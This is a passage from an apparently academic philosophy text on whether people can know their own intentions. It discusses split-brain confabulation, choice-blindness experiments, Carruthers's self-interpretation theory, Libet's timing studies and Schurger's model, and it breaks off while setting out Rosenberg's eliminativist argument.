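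## Split-brain patients, choice blindness and self-interpretation

The shoppers who praised the knit of their stockings had chosen them in the ordinary way, but people can be just as sincere in explaining a choice whose real source was cut off from the part of the brain that produces speech, or a choice they never made.

### The claw and the shovel

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of fibres joining the brain's two hemispheres. Researchers call people who have had this operation split-brain patients. Each hemisphere receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere also controls speech. After the operation, little of this visual information passes between the hemispheres.

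In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a young man known as P.S. They showed him a chicken's claw on his right and a snow scene on his left, so the claw reached only his left hemisphere and the snow only his right. When asked to point to cards that went with what he had seen, he chose a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when the experimenter asked why he had picked each one, he answered that it was simple. He said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

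Nothing suggests that P.S. was lying, but what he said about the shovel was almost certainly false. His left hand went to the shovel because of the snow. *Creative brains* points out that he could have said he didn't know.

His answer also fails the test of grounding, though not completely. If his left hand had picked a broom, he would presumably have given a reason for picking a broom, so what he said depended on which card he had picked, but not on why he had picked it. If his right hemisphere had received a picture of a garden and his hand had still gone to the shovel, he would probably have told the same story about the chicken shed.

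Gazzaniga concluded from such cases that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that uses the information available to it to construct an explanation for whatever the person has just done.

P.S. was mistaken about the cause of a choice, but another of Gazzaniga's demonstrations comes closer to intention. Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and the patient stood up and began to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, the patient said he was going to get a Coke. Ruth says much the same thing when she gets up from her desk, and saying it probably feels the same to her as it did to him.

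The patient said he had stood up to get a Coke. That intention had not made him stand, but he may have had it by the time he finished speaking. If he then went to the fridge, took a Coke and sat down satisfied, it would be odd to deny that he intended to get one. In that case he was right about what he intended and wrong only about why he had stood up.

### One mind or two

The number of minds P.S. had matters to this argument. In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga judged that each of his hemispheres appeared to have mental properties that deserved to be called conscious. They described him as the first split-brain patient who clearly had double conscious processes, and the first with extensive language abilities in both hemispheres.

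If they were right that P.S. had two minds, the P.S. who spoke had not chosen the shovel; somebody else in the same body had. He was guessing at another person's reason, as Ruth does when her flatmate picks up a shovel, but he mistook that person for himself. This serious mistake refutes the claim that nobody can be wrong about what they have chosen. But he did not look for his own reason and fail to find it, because the reason was never his. If P.S. had only one mind, he did misreport a reason of his own.

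Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, reported experiments with two patients that count against the view that split-brain patients have two minds. As in earlier studies, the patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could tell when a stimulus was present anywhere in the visual field, and they recognised what and where it was at well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even on trials where they were confident of what they had seen. The textbook account, by contrast, predicts that patients cannot name what appears on the left. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

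Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that the two sides of the brain may instead have learned to signal to each other. These patients had lived with divided brains for many years, and a tiny movement of the eyes or face might be enough to pass on where something had appeared, though it would be much harder to pass on what it was. They say that in one of the experiments, a patient who had to answer with the "wrong" side could report the location of a stimulus but not its identity.

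They also describe an older patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, though he took longer for larger numbers. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". His answers were accurate and depended on what his right hemisphere had received, but he reached them by going through the possibilities and waiting for a sign. Someone who judged him only by his answers might have thought he simply saw the number.

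Pinto and colleagues answered that the patients pointed to a location about equally fast with either hand, which leaves little time for signalling. Volz and colleagues replied that years of practice might have made the signalling very fast, and that either hemisphere may be able to control simple pointing with either hand. They also objected that Pinto and colleagues had not reported reaction times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative.

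Researchers from both camps then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), in which they agreed that the evidence was insufficient to show whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two. They suggested asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to show the choice only by imagining something particular, which a brain scanner might decode separately in each hemisphere. The two decoded choices should match every time if the patient has a single chooser, whereas two independent choosers picking at random would match about one time in four, and ten times in a row about once in a million attempts. The results could be less clear in practice, since two hemispheres with the same upbringing might have the same favourites. But the test would bear directly on intention, because it is designed to show how many deciders there are rather than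 how many perceivers.

More recent results are mixed. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient who no longer combined information from the two sides automatically, and was unaware of this failure, but could still combine it deliberately. The paper concludes that the conscious mind remains unified while automatic processing divides.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, found the older pattern again in three patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. One of them, T.J., located a touch correctly in all 26 trials when she answered with the thumb of the touched hand. When she had to show the matching spot on her other hand, she was right in 4 of 30 trials, no better than guessing. When the experimenters put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing.

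T.J. also gave her own explanation when she could not arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern with her right hand. After struggling for a while, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then switched to her left hand and quickly matched five of six patterns. Bekir and colleagues call this anecdotal, since she attempted only two patterns with her right hand, but her explanation is hard to believe because she was looking at the cubes with the same eyes throughout.

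A fourth patient in the same study, who had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, showed no sign of disconnection on any task. Spared fibres do not explain the results of Pinto and colleagues, whose patients' scans confirmed a complete cut, but time since surgery might. Bekir and colleagues tested their three fully divided patients between 6 and 34 months after the operation, so these patients had had much less time than Pinto's to learn to signal from one hemisphere to the other, and their brains had had less time to reorganise.

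The tests were also short. One of the three patients named three out of five objects in his left hand, and Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because someone with a one-in-five chance of guessing each object would get at least three right about 6% of the time. But unless he knew which five objects to expect, his chance of guessing each one was much lower, so some information about the objects was probably getting across.

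P.S.'s answer about the shovel counts as confabulation on either view, but for different reasons. If he had two minds, the one that spoke had never seen the snow, whereas if he had one, he may have seen the snow but been unable to put it into words. De Haan and colleagues similarly suggest that patients who say they saw "nothing" on the left may mean only that they could not identify or name what was there. This would make P.S.'s trouble look more like a problem with language than with introspection. But people who cannot find a word usually know they are looking for one, whereas P.S. said the answer was simple.

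### Switched photographs

Split-brain patients are rare, and epilepsy had made their brains unusual even before surgery. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues produced a similar effect in healthy people in 2005. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

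Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs. For three of these pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used sleight of hand to give the participant the face they had just rejected.

Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches as they happened, or 13%. Including switches that people mentioned only in an interview afterwards raised the figure to no more than about a quarter. People noticed more often when they could look for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. They did not notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. Most of those who had noticed nothing said afterwards that they would certainly spot such a switch.

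Participants then explained why they had chosen the face they were now holding. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually picked was not wearing any. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones.

Anscombe's shopper would be in the same position if he didn't notice that he had brought home margarine, and then explained why he had always preferred it. He could still have been right about what he intended in the shop. Likewise, nothing in the experiment suggests that participants were wrong about which face they were pointing to. Their mistake came a few seconds later, when they failed to see that the card did not match their choice.

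The comparison of reasons is more worrying. If people normally remember why they chose something, one might expect them to sound surer or give more detail when there is a real reason to remember. But reports with different sources can sound alike, just as a witness who saw a robbery and one who was only told about it may be equally fluent. Perhaps people explaining a real choice remembered what had struck them, while people explaining a switched one described the card in front of them. A few participants whose card had been switched gave reasons that fitted only the face they had first picked, mentioning a smile, for example, when the woman on the card was not smiling. Those reports were probably based on the original choice.

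Hall, Johansson and colleagues repeated the trick in a supermarket in 2010, with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted two jams, said which they preferred, and were then asked to taste it again and explain why. The jars had a lid and a compartment at each end, so the experimenter could turn them over and serve the other jam. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Other researchers have found the effect with voices and with objects chosen by touch.

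In 2013 the same group published a study of voting intentions. Before a Swedish general election, voters said how they intended to vote and filled in a survey on issues that divided the left from the right. The researchers secretly changed some of the voters' answers so that the total favoured the other side. Voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and 92% accepted the altered total as their own. Nearly half were then willing to consider switching sides.

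Some of these voters may have misread their own intentions after seeing false evidence of their opinions, or they may have changed their minds. A person who comes to think that she agrees with the right on taxes and schools has a new reason to vote for it. If she then says she might, she may be reporting her new state of mind accurately. Even if she gives a different answer when asked again the next day, the questioner still can't tell which happened.

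The studies have other limits. Some participants may have noticed a switch and been too polite to mention it, although the later interviews were meant to catch this. The choices also mattered little to participants, and few people would miss a switch in a choice as important as whom to marry. Petitmengin and colleagues also found that people detect many more switches after an interviewer has helped them recall how they chose.

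### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks everybody interprets themselves all the time, as P.S. and the people with the switched photographs did. He holds that people have a single faculty for attributing beliefs, decisions and intentions, which evolved for understanding others, and that they use the same faculty on themselves. It has no direct access to anyone's decisions and works only from what a person can sense, including what she sees herself doing, what she feels in her body, and the words and pictures that run through her head. *The Opacity of Mind and Experiments on Intuition, Meditation, and Free Will* (Rimkevičius, 2019) sets out the theory in detail and defends it.

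He accepts that people have ready access to their own sensations. If Ruth hears the sentence "I'll go on Saturday" in her head, she knows she has heard it. But she has to interpret it, just as she would if her flatmate said it aloud. It might be a decision, a line from a song, or a way of trying out how the idea feels. She usually interprets it so fast that she doesn't notice.

Carruthers also denies that the inner sentence "I'll go" is itself a decision. On his view, hearing it in her head settles nothing for Ruth unless she takes it to mean that she has decided, and wants to do what she has decided. Otherwise the words would influence her no more than someone else's remark. Any real decision happened outside her awareness. If Sarah Paul is right that such words can be the decision, Ruth is aware of her decision as she makes it, because she hears the words.

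Carruthers's theory doesn't imply that people are usually wrong about themselves. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers thinks self-interpretation gives people knowledge, but calls it "not very reliable" and leaves open whether people know their own attitudes better than other people's. Carruthers suggests that people have a strong impression of direct access because they evolved a false but useful belief that their own minds are open to them.

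Carruthers has several arguments for the theory, and the one from confabulation goes roughly as follows.

1. People sometimes credit themselves with intentions and reasons by interpreting what they have done.
2. When they do this, they cannot tell that they are interpreting. It seems to them that they simply know.
3. So the fact that people seem simply to know their own minds is no evidence that they ever do.
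4. The faculty that people use on others can account for their correct reports about themselves as well as their mistaken ones.
5. So there is no reason to suppose that people have a second way of knowing their intentions, and they probably always interpret.

The first three steps are strong. P.S. thought his answer was simple, and the participants in the 2005 study sounded as certain about switched choices as about real ones. If Ruth defends her knowledge of her own intentions by saying that she doesn't seem to be working anything out, she is relying on an impression that the man who went for a Coke may also have had.

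But this case isn't enough to show that people never detect their own decisions. When a coffee stain covers a word in a letter, the reader fills it in from the rest of the sentence, often without noticing, but she still reads the other words by looking at them. Similarly, P.S.'s left hemisphere had no information about the snow. If people normally detect their own decisions and rely on interpretation when there is nothing to detect, we would also expect P.S. to make something up.

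Suppose a patient like P.S. is 90% likely to invent a reason if Carruthers's theory is true, and also 90% likely if people have a second faculty and use interpretation only as a fallback. Observing that he invented a reason should then not change our confidence in either theory. If the fallback theory made it only 45% likely, the same observation would double the odds in favour of Carruthers's theory. He needs cases of this second kind, in which a person has a decision or belief available to detect but still gets it wrong because the outward evidence suggests a different one.

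Carruthers thinks people sometimes misattribute their own attitudes because they have misleading sensory evidence about them, and Rimkevičius lists this among the theory's main predictions. In a 1980 experiment by Gary Wells and Richard Petty, students who believed they were testing headphones nodded or shook their heads while listening to an editorial. Those who nodded said they agreed with it more than those who shook their heads. Carruthers interprets this as the students treating their own nods as evidence of what they thought.

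The same difficulty arises here as with the Swedish voters. Nodding might have changed what the students thought, perhaps by making them more receptive as they listened, in which case their reports were correct. To show that they misreported an unchanged opinion, researchers would need to measure that opinion without asking the students or relying on anything else that nodding could affect. The switched photographs don't show people misreporting a current mental state either, because the participants explained their choices after making them. A person can detect her current decisions perfectly and still forget a face she chose earlier.

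The remaining argument for Carruthers's view is simplicity. A theory with one faculty is simpler than a theory with two, and everyone agrees that people can interpret minds. This gives his view some advantage if the evidence is otherwise even, but that is a weaker conclusion than the word "always" implies, and a modest amount of evidence for a second faculty would overturn it.

### A separate monitoring mechanism

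In their 2003 book *Mindreading*, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed that people learn of their own beliefs and intentions through simple mechanisms. They assume that the brain stores beliefs, desires and intentions as representations. If Ruth believes the tap works, one mechanism takes the stored representation "the tap works", adds "I believe that" to the front and stores the result as a new belief. She therefore does not need a theory of minds to learn that she believes it. A similar mechanism could turn an intention to fetch water into the belief "I intend to fetch water".

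Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting mental states from reasoning about them. If somebody asks Ruth why she decided to get up, the detection mechanism can't supply the answer, because it detects what she intends, not what caused the intention. She has to infer the cause from what she knows about people, and she may confabulate. This fits the experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people made errors about causes but conceded that people know their plans. It also fits the case of P.S., who reported that he had picked a shovel but explained the choice wrongly.

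If there are two mechanisms, an injury or a disorder should sometimes damage one and spare the other. Nichols and Stich thought autism provided an example. Many autistic people have difficulty working out what others think, but in a small study in 1994, three men with Asperger's syndrome could describe their own inner experiences. Carruthers replies that all three could also pass at least simple tests of understanding other people's beliefs, so they had some of the ability his theory says they needed. He predicts that nobody will have one ability without the other, and that children will acquire them together.

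Three people are too few to decide this. The prediction is also hard to test because nearly everyone who can answer an experimenter's questions about their own thoughts can also understand other people to some extent. A person who had completely lost one of these abilities but kept the other would be much better evidence than any number of people who are slightly worse at one.

### Thoughts without words

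The psychologist Russell Hurlburt ran the 1994 study with two colleagues, using a method he had developed for sampling experience. Participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments during the day, and they note down whatever was in their experience just before the beep. An interviewer later goes through each moment with them in detail, trying to separate what they experienced from what they suppose they must have experienced.

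People often report inner speech or pictures, but Hurlburt also found what he calls unsymbolised thinking, in which a person thinks something definite without words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in his car or his pickup truck, and said that she had neither heard the question in her head nor pictured either vehicle. In a study published in 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled ten moments from each of 30 students and found unsymbolised thinking in 22% of the samples.

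These reports are a problem for Carruthers's theory that people learn what they think only by interpreting words, images, feelings and behaviour. Rimkevičius lists as the theory's first prediction that people should not know a thought when they have nothing to interpret. But the woman apparently knew exactly what she was wondering, and nobody could have worked it out by watching her.

Carruthers replies that the beep itself may prompt the interpretation. If it sounds while a man is standing in front of two boxes of cereal in a supermarket, he will say that he was wondering which to buy, and may add that there were no words in his head. But he can see where he is standing and what he is looking at, and an onlooker would also say that he was wondering which to buy. He could have interpreted himself just after the beep and mistaken that interpretation for something he was already aware of.

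This is plausible for the man with the cereal but less plausible for the woman with the friend, because Hurlburt finds many thoughts unrelated to what the person is doing or looking at. Carruthers can still say that she had other clues, such as a message from the friend that morning, a feeling of curiosity, or an image that vanished before she could report it. There may always be some such clue, but if he can always appeal to one that nobody noticed, no sample could be evidence against the theory.

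On Carruthers's theory, people know their inner words and pictures better than any other part of their minds. If he rejects a woman's report that she had none, he has to say that people are often wrong even about these, at least when they recall them a moment later. Hurlburt can't just take her word for it either, since many of his participants first say they were thinking in words, then withdraw the claim when the interviewer asks which words.

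## Libet's clock and the moment of deciding

Hurlburt asks people what they were thinking when a beeper sounded. In the early 1980s the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet instead asked people when they felt the urge to move a hand. Most discussions of his experiment concern free will, but it also bears on how accurately people can time their own decisions.

### The spot of light

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested six college students but could use only five sets of results because one student's brain recordings were too poor. Each student reclined in a lounge chair facing a small round screen. A spot of light circled near the screen's edge like the second hand of a clock, but took only 2.56 seconds to go round. A scale divided the circle into 60 "seconds", each lasting about 43 milliseconds.

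The students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen, waited for the spot to go round once, and then flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. Libet and colleagues asked them not to plan the movement but to let the urge "appear on its own". A few seconds later, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Researchers call this reported time W.

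Electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that can begin a second or more before people move at a time of their own choosing. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described it in 1965. Libet and colleagues could not measure it reliably from a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from each series of 40 movements.

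The researchers also tested how well people could use the clock. In a control task, the students felt a faint pulse on the back of the hand at an unpredictable time and reported where the spot had been when they felt it. On average, they placed the pulse 47 milliseconds too early. In other series of trials, they reported when they had moved.

When the students said that all 40 movements had been spontaneous, the readiness potential usually began about 535 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students reported wanting to move (W) about 204 milliseconds before the muscle became active, and reported moving 86 milliseconds before it did. When they had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began more than a second ahead. Subtracting the error in the control task moves W to about 150 milliseconds before the muscle became active, which slightly widens the gap between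 W and the start of the readiness potential.

The students therefore reported moving before their muscles did. Libet and colleagues suggest that they may have noticed the brain's command to move rather than the movement itself. Average W also varied widely between students and between series. One student's ranged from 54 to 188 milliseconds before muscle activity, and another's from 208 to 422.

Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of any intention to perform it. This conclusion holds only if the readiness potential marks the beginning of the act and W, the reported time of the urge, is close to the actual time.

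The scalp recording can't show when someone became aware of an urge. Libet and colleagues accept that only the person has access to this event, by introspection, so they have to rely on her report. They could check the students' reports of the pulse because they knew when they had delivered it, but they had no such check on W, the reported time of the urge.

Critics of introspection often cite the experiment, and Alex Rosenberg uses such findings to argue that consciousness is no guide to cognition. But if people can misplace an urge by 350 milliseconds, the students may have first felt theirs when the readiness potential began, and the experiment does not show that anything happened unconsciously. If their reports were accurate to within about 50 milliseconds, people are remarkably good at timing a brief event in their own minds. The experiment could still show that people are wrong about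 causes when they think their conscious urges start their movements, but only if they are roughly right about when they felt those urges.

### Changing the reported time after the movement

If people notice when they decide to move, nothing that happens after the movement should change the time they report. Banks and Isham (2009), in *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, tested this by playing a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds after people responded, to make the response seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. At every delay except the shortest, they placed the decision after their muscles had begun to move, which can't be right if the decision produced the movement.

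In another experiment, people watched their own hand on video. When the video was delayed by 120 milliseconds, they reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than when it wasn't. Banks and Isham concluded that people infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. However, if people had inferred this from the video alone, the reported time should have moved by the full 120 milliseconds. They could also feel their hand moving, which may account for the difference, or they may have combined the inference with some separate impression of the decision.

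In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution*, Lau, Rogers and Passingham (2007) applied magnetic pulses to a brain region involved in preparing movements, either immediately after people moved or 200 milliseconds later. People then judged their intention to have come earlier, and their movement later, than they otherwise would have. The effect was about the same size at both delays. The urge was already over when the pulses came, so they can only have affected how people remembered or worked out when the urge occurred.

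No single simple rule easily explains these experiments. If people always worked out when they decided by subtracting a fixed amount from the time they seemed to move, the magnetic pulse should have made both times later. Instead, it made the movement seem later and the decision seem earlier. Lau and colleagues suggest that people estimate the time of an intention by combining several uncertain signals, some of which arise only after the movement.

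*Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (2022) reports that altering the clock changes the times people give. Libet's own theory raises another problem. According to *Decoding time from space* (2026), a review of such clocks, he held that people become aware of a touch about half a second after it happens, but that the brain backdates the experience to the time of the touch. If he was right, people can be very accurate about when something touched them and quite wrong about when they became aware of it. Accurately timing the pulse on the hand therefore doesn't show that they can accurately report when they became aware of an urge.

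*Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013) describes a range of possible conclusions from this research, from reports on Libet's clock being merely imprecise to their being confabulations based on what people sense during and after the movement. Banks and Isham's results rule out the most optimistic view, that people simply read the time of a decision off the clock, but they do not show that people invent the decision itself. Similarly, a witness to a car crash might have heard the brakes squeal but misjudged when, because she relied on the time of the bang.

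### Had the brain already decided?

Libet's argument also assumes that the readiness potential begins when the brain starts to initiate a movement. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger has proposed that it may largely be a result of averaging. In his model, a level of brain activity, x, drifts up and down at random, and a person moves when it happens to reach a threshold. After each short interval Δt, the new level is:

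x + (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

I is a steady upward push. The leak, k, pulls the level down more strongly the higher it is. ξ is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive and typically about 1 in size, and c sets how strongly it affects the level. *Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) uses I = 0.11, k = 0.5 and c = 0.1, with a threshold of 0.298.

With these values, the push and the leak cancel out at 0.22, which is below the threshold, so without random changes the person would never move. Suppose the level is 0.22 and we follow it in steps of a tenth of a second, so that a typical random change is about 0.032. One upward change takes the level to 0.252. A second takes it to 0.282, allowing for the leak, and a third takes it to 0.310, which is past the threshold, so the hand moves. But if the second change had been downwards, the level would have fallen back to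 0.218 and the person would have gone on waiting, so at 0.252 it was not yet settled that she was about to move.

Suppose we record many such movements, line them up at the moment the level reached the threshold, and average the levels leading up to it. The average will rise smoothly towards the threshold because we have picked out moments when the level had just been climbing. A river's average height over the days before its floods would also rise, but that would not mean each flood had become inevitable when the average began to rise.

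Libet and colleagues anticipated such an objection. They replied that even if activity has to reach a threshold before the brain decides, something must bias the random fluctuations when the readiness potential begins. Schurger's model shows that no such bias is needed. Once the level has settled around 0.22, the push and the leak follow the same rule throughout, and the average still rises before each movement.

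On this model, the brain commits to moving much later than Libet thought. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018) puts the time at about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to W after the correction for the control task. This may be a coincidence, but if the model is right, the students could have been reporting the time of the decision fairly accurately.

Schurger and colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with unpredictable sounds and asking them to press a button as fast as they could. If activity happens to be near the threshold when the sound comes, the person should respond faster. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (2016) reports that a slow negative drift did precede the fastest responses, and that it began well before the sound, so people couldn't have been preparing to respond to it. Single movements also don't all follow the averaged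 pattern. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025), the voltage shifts negative before about two thirds of movements and positive before the rest.

These results weaken Libet's claim but don't establish Schurger's model. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) argues that other models explain many of the same facts. In one of them, activity rises in a straight line to the threshold, at a different speed each time. If nothing intervened, the speed would fix the moment of movement as soon as the rise began. Some process outside awareness could then determine the time of a movement seconds in advance, which is closer to Libet's view.

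Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, also tried a version of his model with random input that changes more slowly, as brain activity does. Gavenas and colleagues note that this version had some support, because the readiness potential was larger when people moved after a shorter wait. They did not find this difference in their own data.

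### Interrupting people before they move

Other researchers have tried to do without the clock. In a method devised by Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett, people move when they like while tones sound at random. *Probing for Intentions* (2019), which has the same main title as the later paper by Gavenas and colleagues, explains that participants cancel the movement if they already intend to move when they hear a tone, and otherwise ignore the tone.

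Matsuhashi and Hallett used tones as a signal to cancel a movement, and placed awareness of the intention to move much earlier than Libet's 200 milliseconds before movement. Suppose a woman always becomes aware of her intention one second before she moves, and needs 200 milliseconds to stop herself. If a tone sounds between one second and 200 milliseconds before she would have moved, she cancels the movement. The movements she does make will therefore have almost no tones in that interval before them, and the start of this gap marks when she became aware of her intention.

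The result suggests that people may be aware of an intention for some time before the moment they would report on a clock. But a tone might make people notice a state they would otherwise have missed, or prompt them to form an intention and then cancel it. Carruthers similarly says that the beep in Hurlburt's sampling may prompt people to interpret themselves.

Elisabeth Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues interrupted people at random and asked whether they had already begun preparing to move. Gavenas and colleagues report that something like a readiness potential appeared before the interruption when people said yes, but not when they said no. In a later experiment, a computer monitored people's brain activity and interrupted them either when it detected a readiness potential or when it detected none. People were more likely to say they had been preparing when a readiness potential was present.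 These results suggest that the reports are grounded, since different brain activity went with different answers.

Gavenas and colleagues suspected that some people in the earlier studies had been too close to moving to stop. They asked 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press the space bar whenever they liked. If a tone sounded first, the students had to stop themselves and say whether they had been preparing to move. They said yes after about 27% of the tones and no after about 40%. After another 24%, they pressed the bar within 200 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to stop.

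A readiness potential preceded both ordinary movements and failures to stop. But among the 20 students whose brain recordings the researchers analysed, it was no larger before a yes than before a no, and the data favoured no difference by about 11 to 1. When the researchers counted the failures to stop as yeses, the difference that Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had found reappeared.

The answers were not random, though. Students were more likely to say yes the longer they had been waiting, but this is poor evidence of introspection, because anyone with a stopwatch could have guessed that a student who had waited a long time was about to move. Students were also more likely to say yes if a brain rhythm that usually weakens as people prepare to move had weakened shortly before the tone. This is better evidence, since an observer without electrodes could not have detected the change.

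Gavenas and colleagues got the best fit to their results from a model in which activity wanders, as Schurger supposes, and a person says yes if it keeps rising during the 200 milliseconds or so after the tone. Her answer would then depend on a real state of her brain, but a slightly later one than the question was about. Critics of the transparency method worry that asking someone about her mind can produce a new state instead of revealing an old one, and the same thing might happen here during those 200 milliseconds.

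Newer experiments use more natural actions than pressing a single key. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, interrupted people who were typing words in a verbal fluency task. In two experiments with 51 participants, awareness of an intention emerged more than a second before the action. That is much earlier than W, but people typing a word they have thought of know what is coming next, whereas Libet asked his students not to plan ahead.

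*Neural mechanisms of awareness of action* (2026) compares moves that people were and weren't aware of making in a sliding-block game. A negative drift began about 600 milliseconds before both kinds of move, and its size did not differ significantly between them. The drift resembled the last part of the readiness potential but was further back on the head. If the two are related, the presence of a readiness potential does not show whether a person is aware of what she is doing.

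### Urges and intentions

Surgeons sometimes stimulate the brain electrically while a patient is awake. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes work by Itzhak Fried and colleagues in which a weak current in the supplementary motor area, near the top of the brain, gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body. A stronger current at the same spot made the muscles in that body part contract. Michel Desmurget and colleagues also produced "an urge to move" by stimulating the parietal cortex, further back. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic stimulation of the parietal cortex produced no sensation of movement. But that experiment was not a repetition of Desmurget's, because it mostly stimulated different places, used much shorter bursts, and asked about feelings of movement rather than intention.

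A patient who reports an urge during such stimulation is right that she has it. If the surgeon had stimulated elsewhere, she might have reported a different urge or none, so her reports seem to be grounded in the urges she has. She would be wrong, though, to think the urge came from her own deliberation.

But an urge is not an intention. A patient can feel an urge to raise her arm without having settled on raising it, just as a concertgoer can feel an urge to cough and be determined not to. Libet and colleagues described W to their students as the time of an "urge", "intention" or "decision", and the students mostly preferred "urge" or "wanting". The students also reported some urges that they did not act on, waiting instead for another. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet argued that people can veto an act after becoming aware of their intention to perform it. If they can, at least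 some of what he timed came before they had settled on moving.

Before each trial began, the students had also agreed to flick their wrists. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that the conscious intention to move therefore came before the readiness potential, and that only awareness of the exact timing came late. A student who said "I'm going to flick my wrist soon" as the spot began to circle would have been right. She didn't yet know exactly when she would move, but in Schurger's model the moment had not yet been determined.

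Stimulation can also make what people do differ from what they intend. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* (2020) describes patients who performed a hand movement during surgery and reported whether it was still going correctly. When surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex and the hand stopped, the patients said it was going correctly in eight of nine trials. When surgeons stopped the hand by stimulating an area that receives sensations from the body, patients always noticed. The patients in the first group presumably still knew what they were trying to do. They did not know whether they were doing it, like Davidson's carbon copier, but were more confident than he was that they were succeeding.

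### The shared mouse

Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argued that people infer that their intentions cause their actions, much as they infer that one billiard ball has set another moving, rather than perceiving it directly. As Nahmias (2005) summarises the theory, people make this inference when the thought comes immediately before the action, the thought matches the action, and they notice no other likely cause. Wegner and Wheatley ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. If the branch moved every time we thought this, we would begin to feel that we were moving it.

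The Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait* describes a test of the theory in which each participant sat beside someone secretly working for the researchers. Both put their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer over a picture of many small objects, stopped from time to time, and rated how far they had intended each stop. The participant heard words through headphones. On some trials, the word named an object in the picture, such as a swan, and the accomplice forced the pointer to stop there. Participants were more inclined to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word a few seconds before it than if they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

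This goes beyond a mistake about timing, because a person may be crediting herself with an intention she never had. But the participant's fingers were on the moving board, so she had some reason to think she had helped stop the pointer. Hearing "swan" might also have made her want to stop at the swan, and she might have felt the pointer heading there and gone along with it. She would then have had an intention, though the accomplice would have stopped the pointer without it. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what she intended just before the stop, and they can't learn that from a rating she gave afterwards.

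Wegner and Wheatley also describe a 1992 experiment by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues, in which people chose whether to move their left or right index finger while a magnetic pulse stimulated one side of the brain. People tended to move the finger opposite the stimulated side, especially when they responded quickly, but still felt that they were choosing freely. Wegner and Wheatley note that the researchers did not explain in detail how they assessed this feeling. Even if the participants did feel this way, their only mistake was to think that nothing outside them had influenced the choice. A man whose right finger moved because of the pulse could still have said correctly, as he began to move it, that he was moving his right finger.

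## Rosenberg's argument that consciousness is no guide to cognition

Alex Rosenberg would not even accept that the man under the magnetic pulse knew which finger he was moving, because he thinks nothing in the man's head was about his finger.

The obvious reply is that people can tell by introspection that they are thinking about something. Ruth, for example, need only think of the kitchen tap to notice that she is thinking of it. Rosenberg answers this reply in *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), having attacked introspection more broadly in chapter 7 of his popular book *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011). His argument across the two texts is roughly as follows.

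1. When people think, it feels to them as if their thoughts were about things.
2. Nobody else can observe this feeling, so nobody else can check whether it comes only with thoughts that really are about something.
3. Where scientists can check what introspection suggests about the workings of the mind, it is often wrong.
4. The feeling could arise even if no thought were about anything.
5. So the feeling is not good evidence that thoughts are about anything.
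6. The brain states that neuroscientists have found storing information and guiding behaviour are not about anything.
7. So no thought is about anything, and there are no beliefs, desires or intentions.

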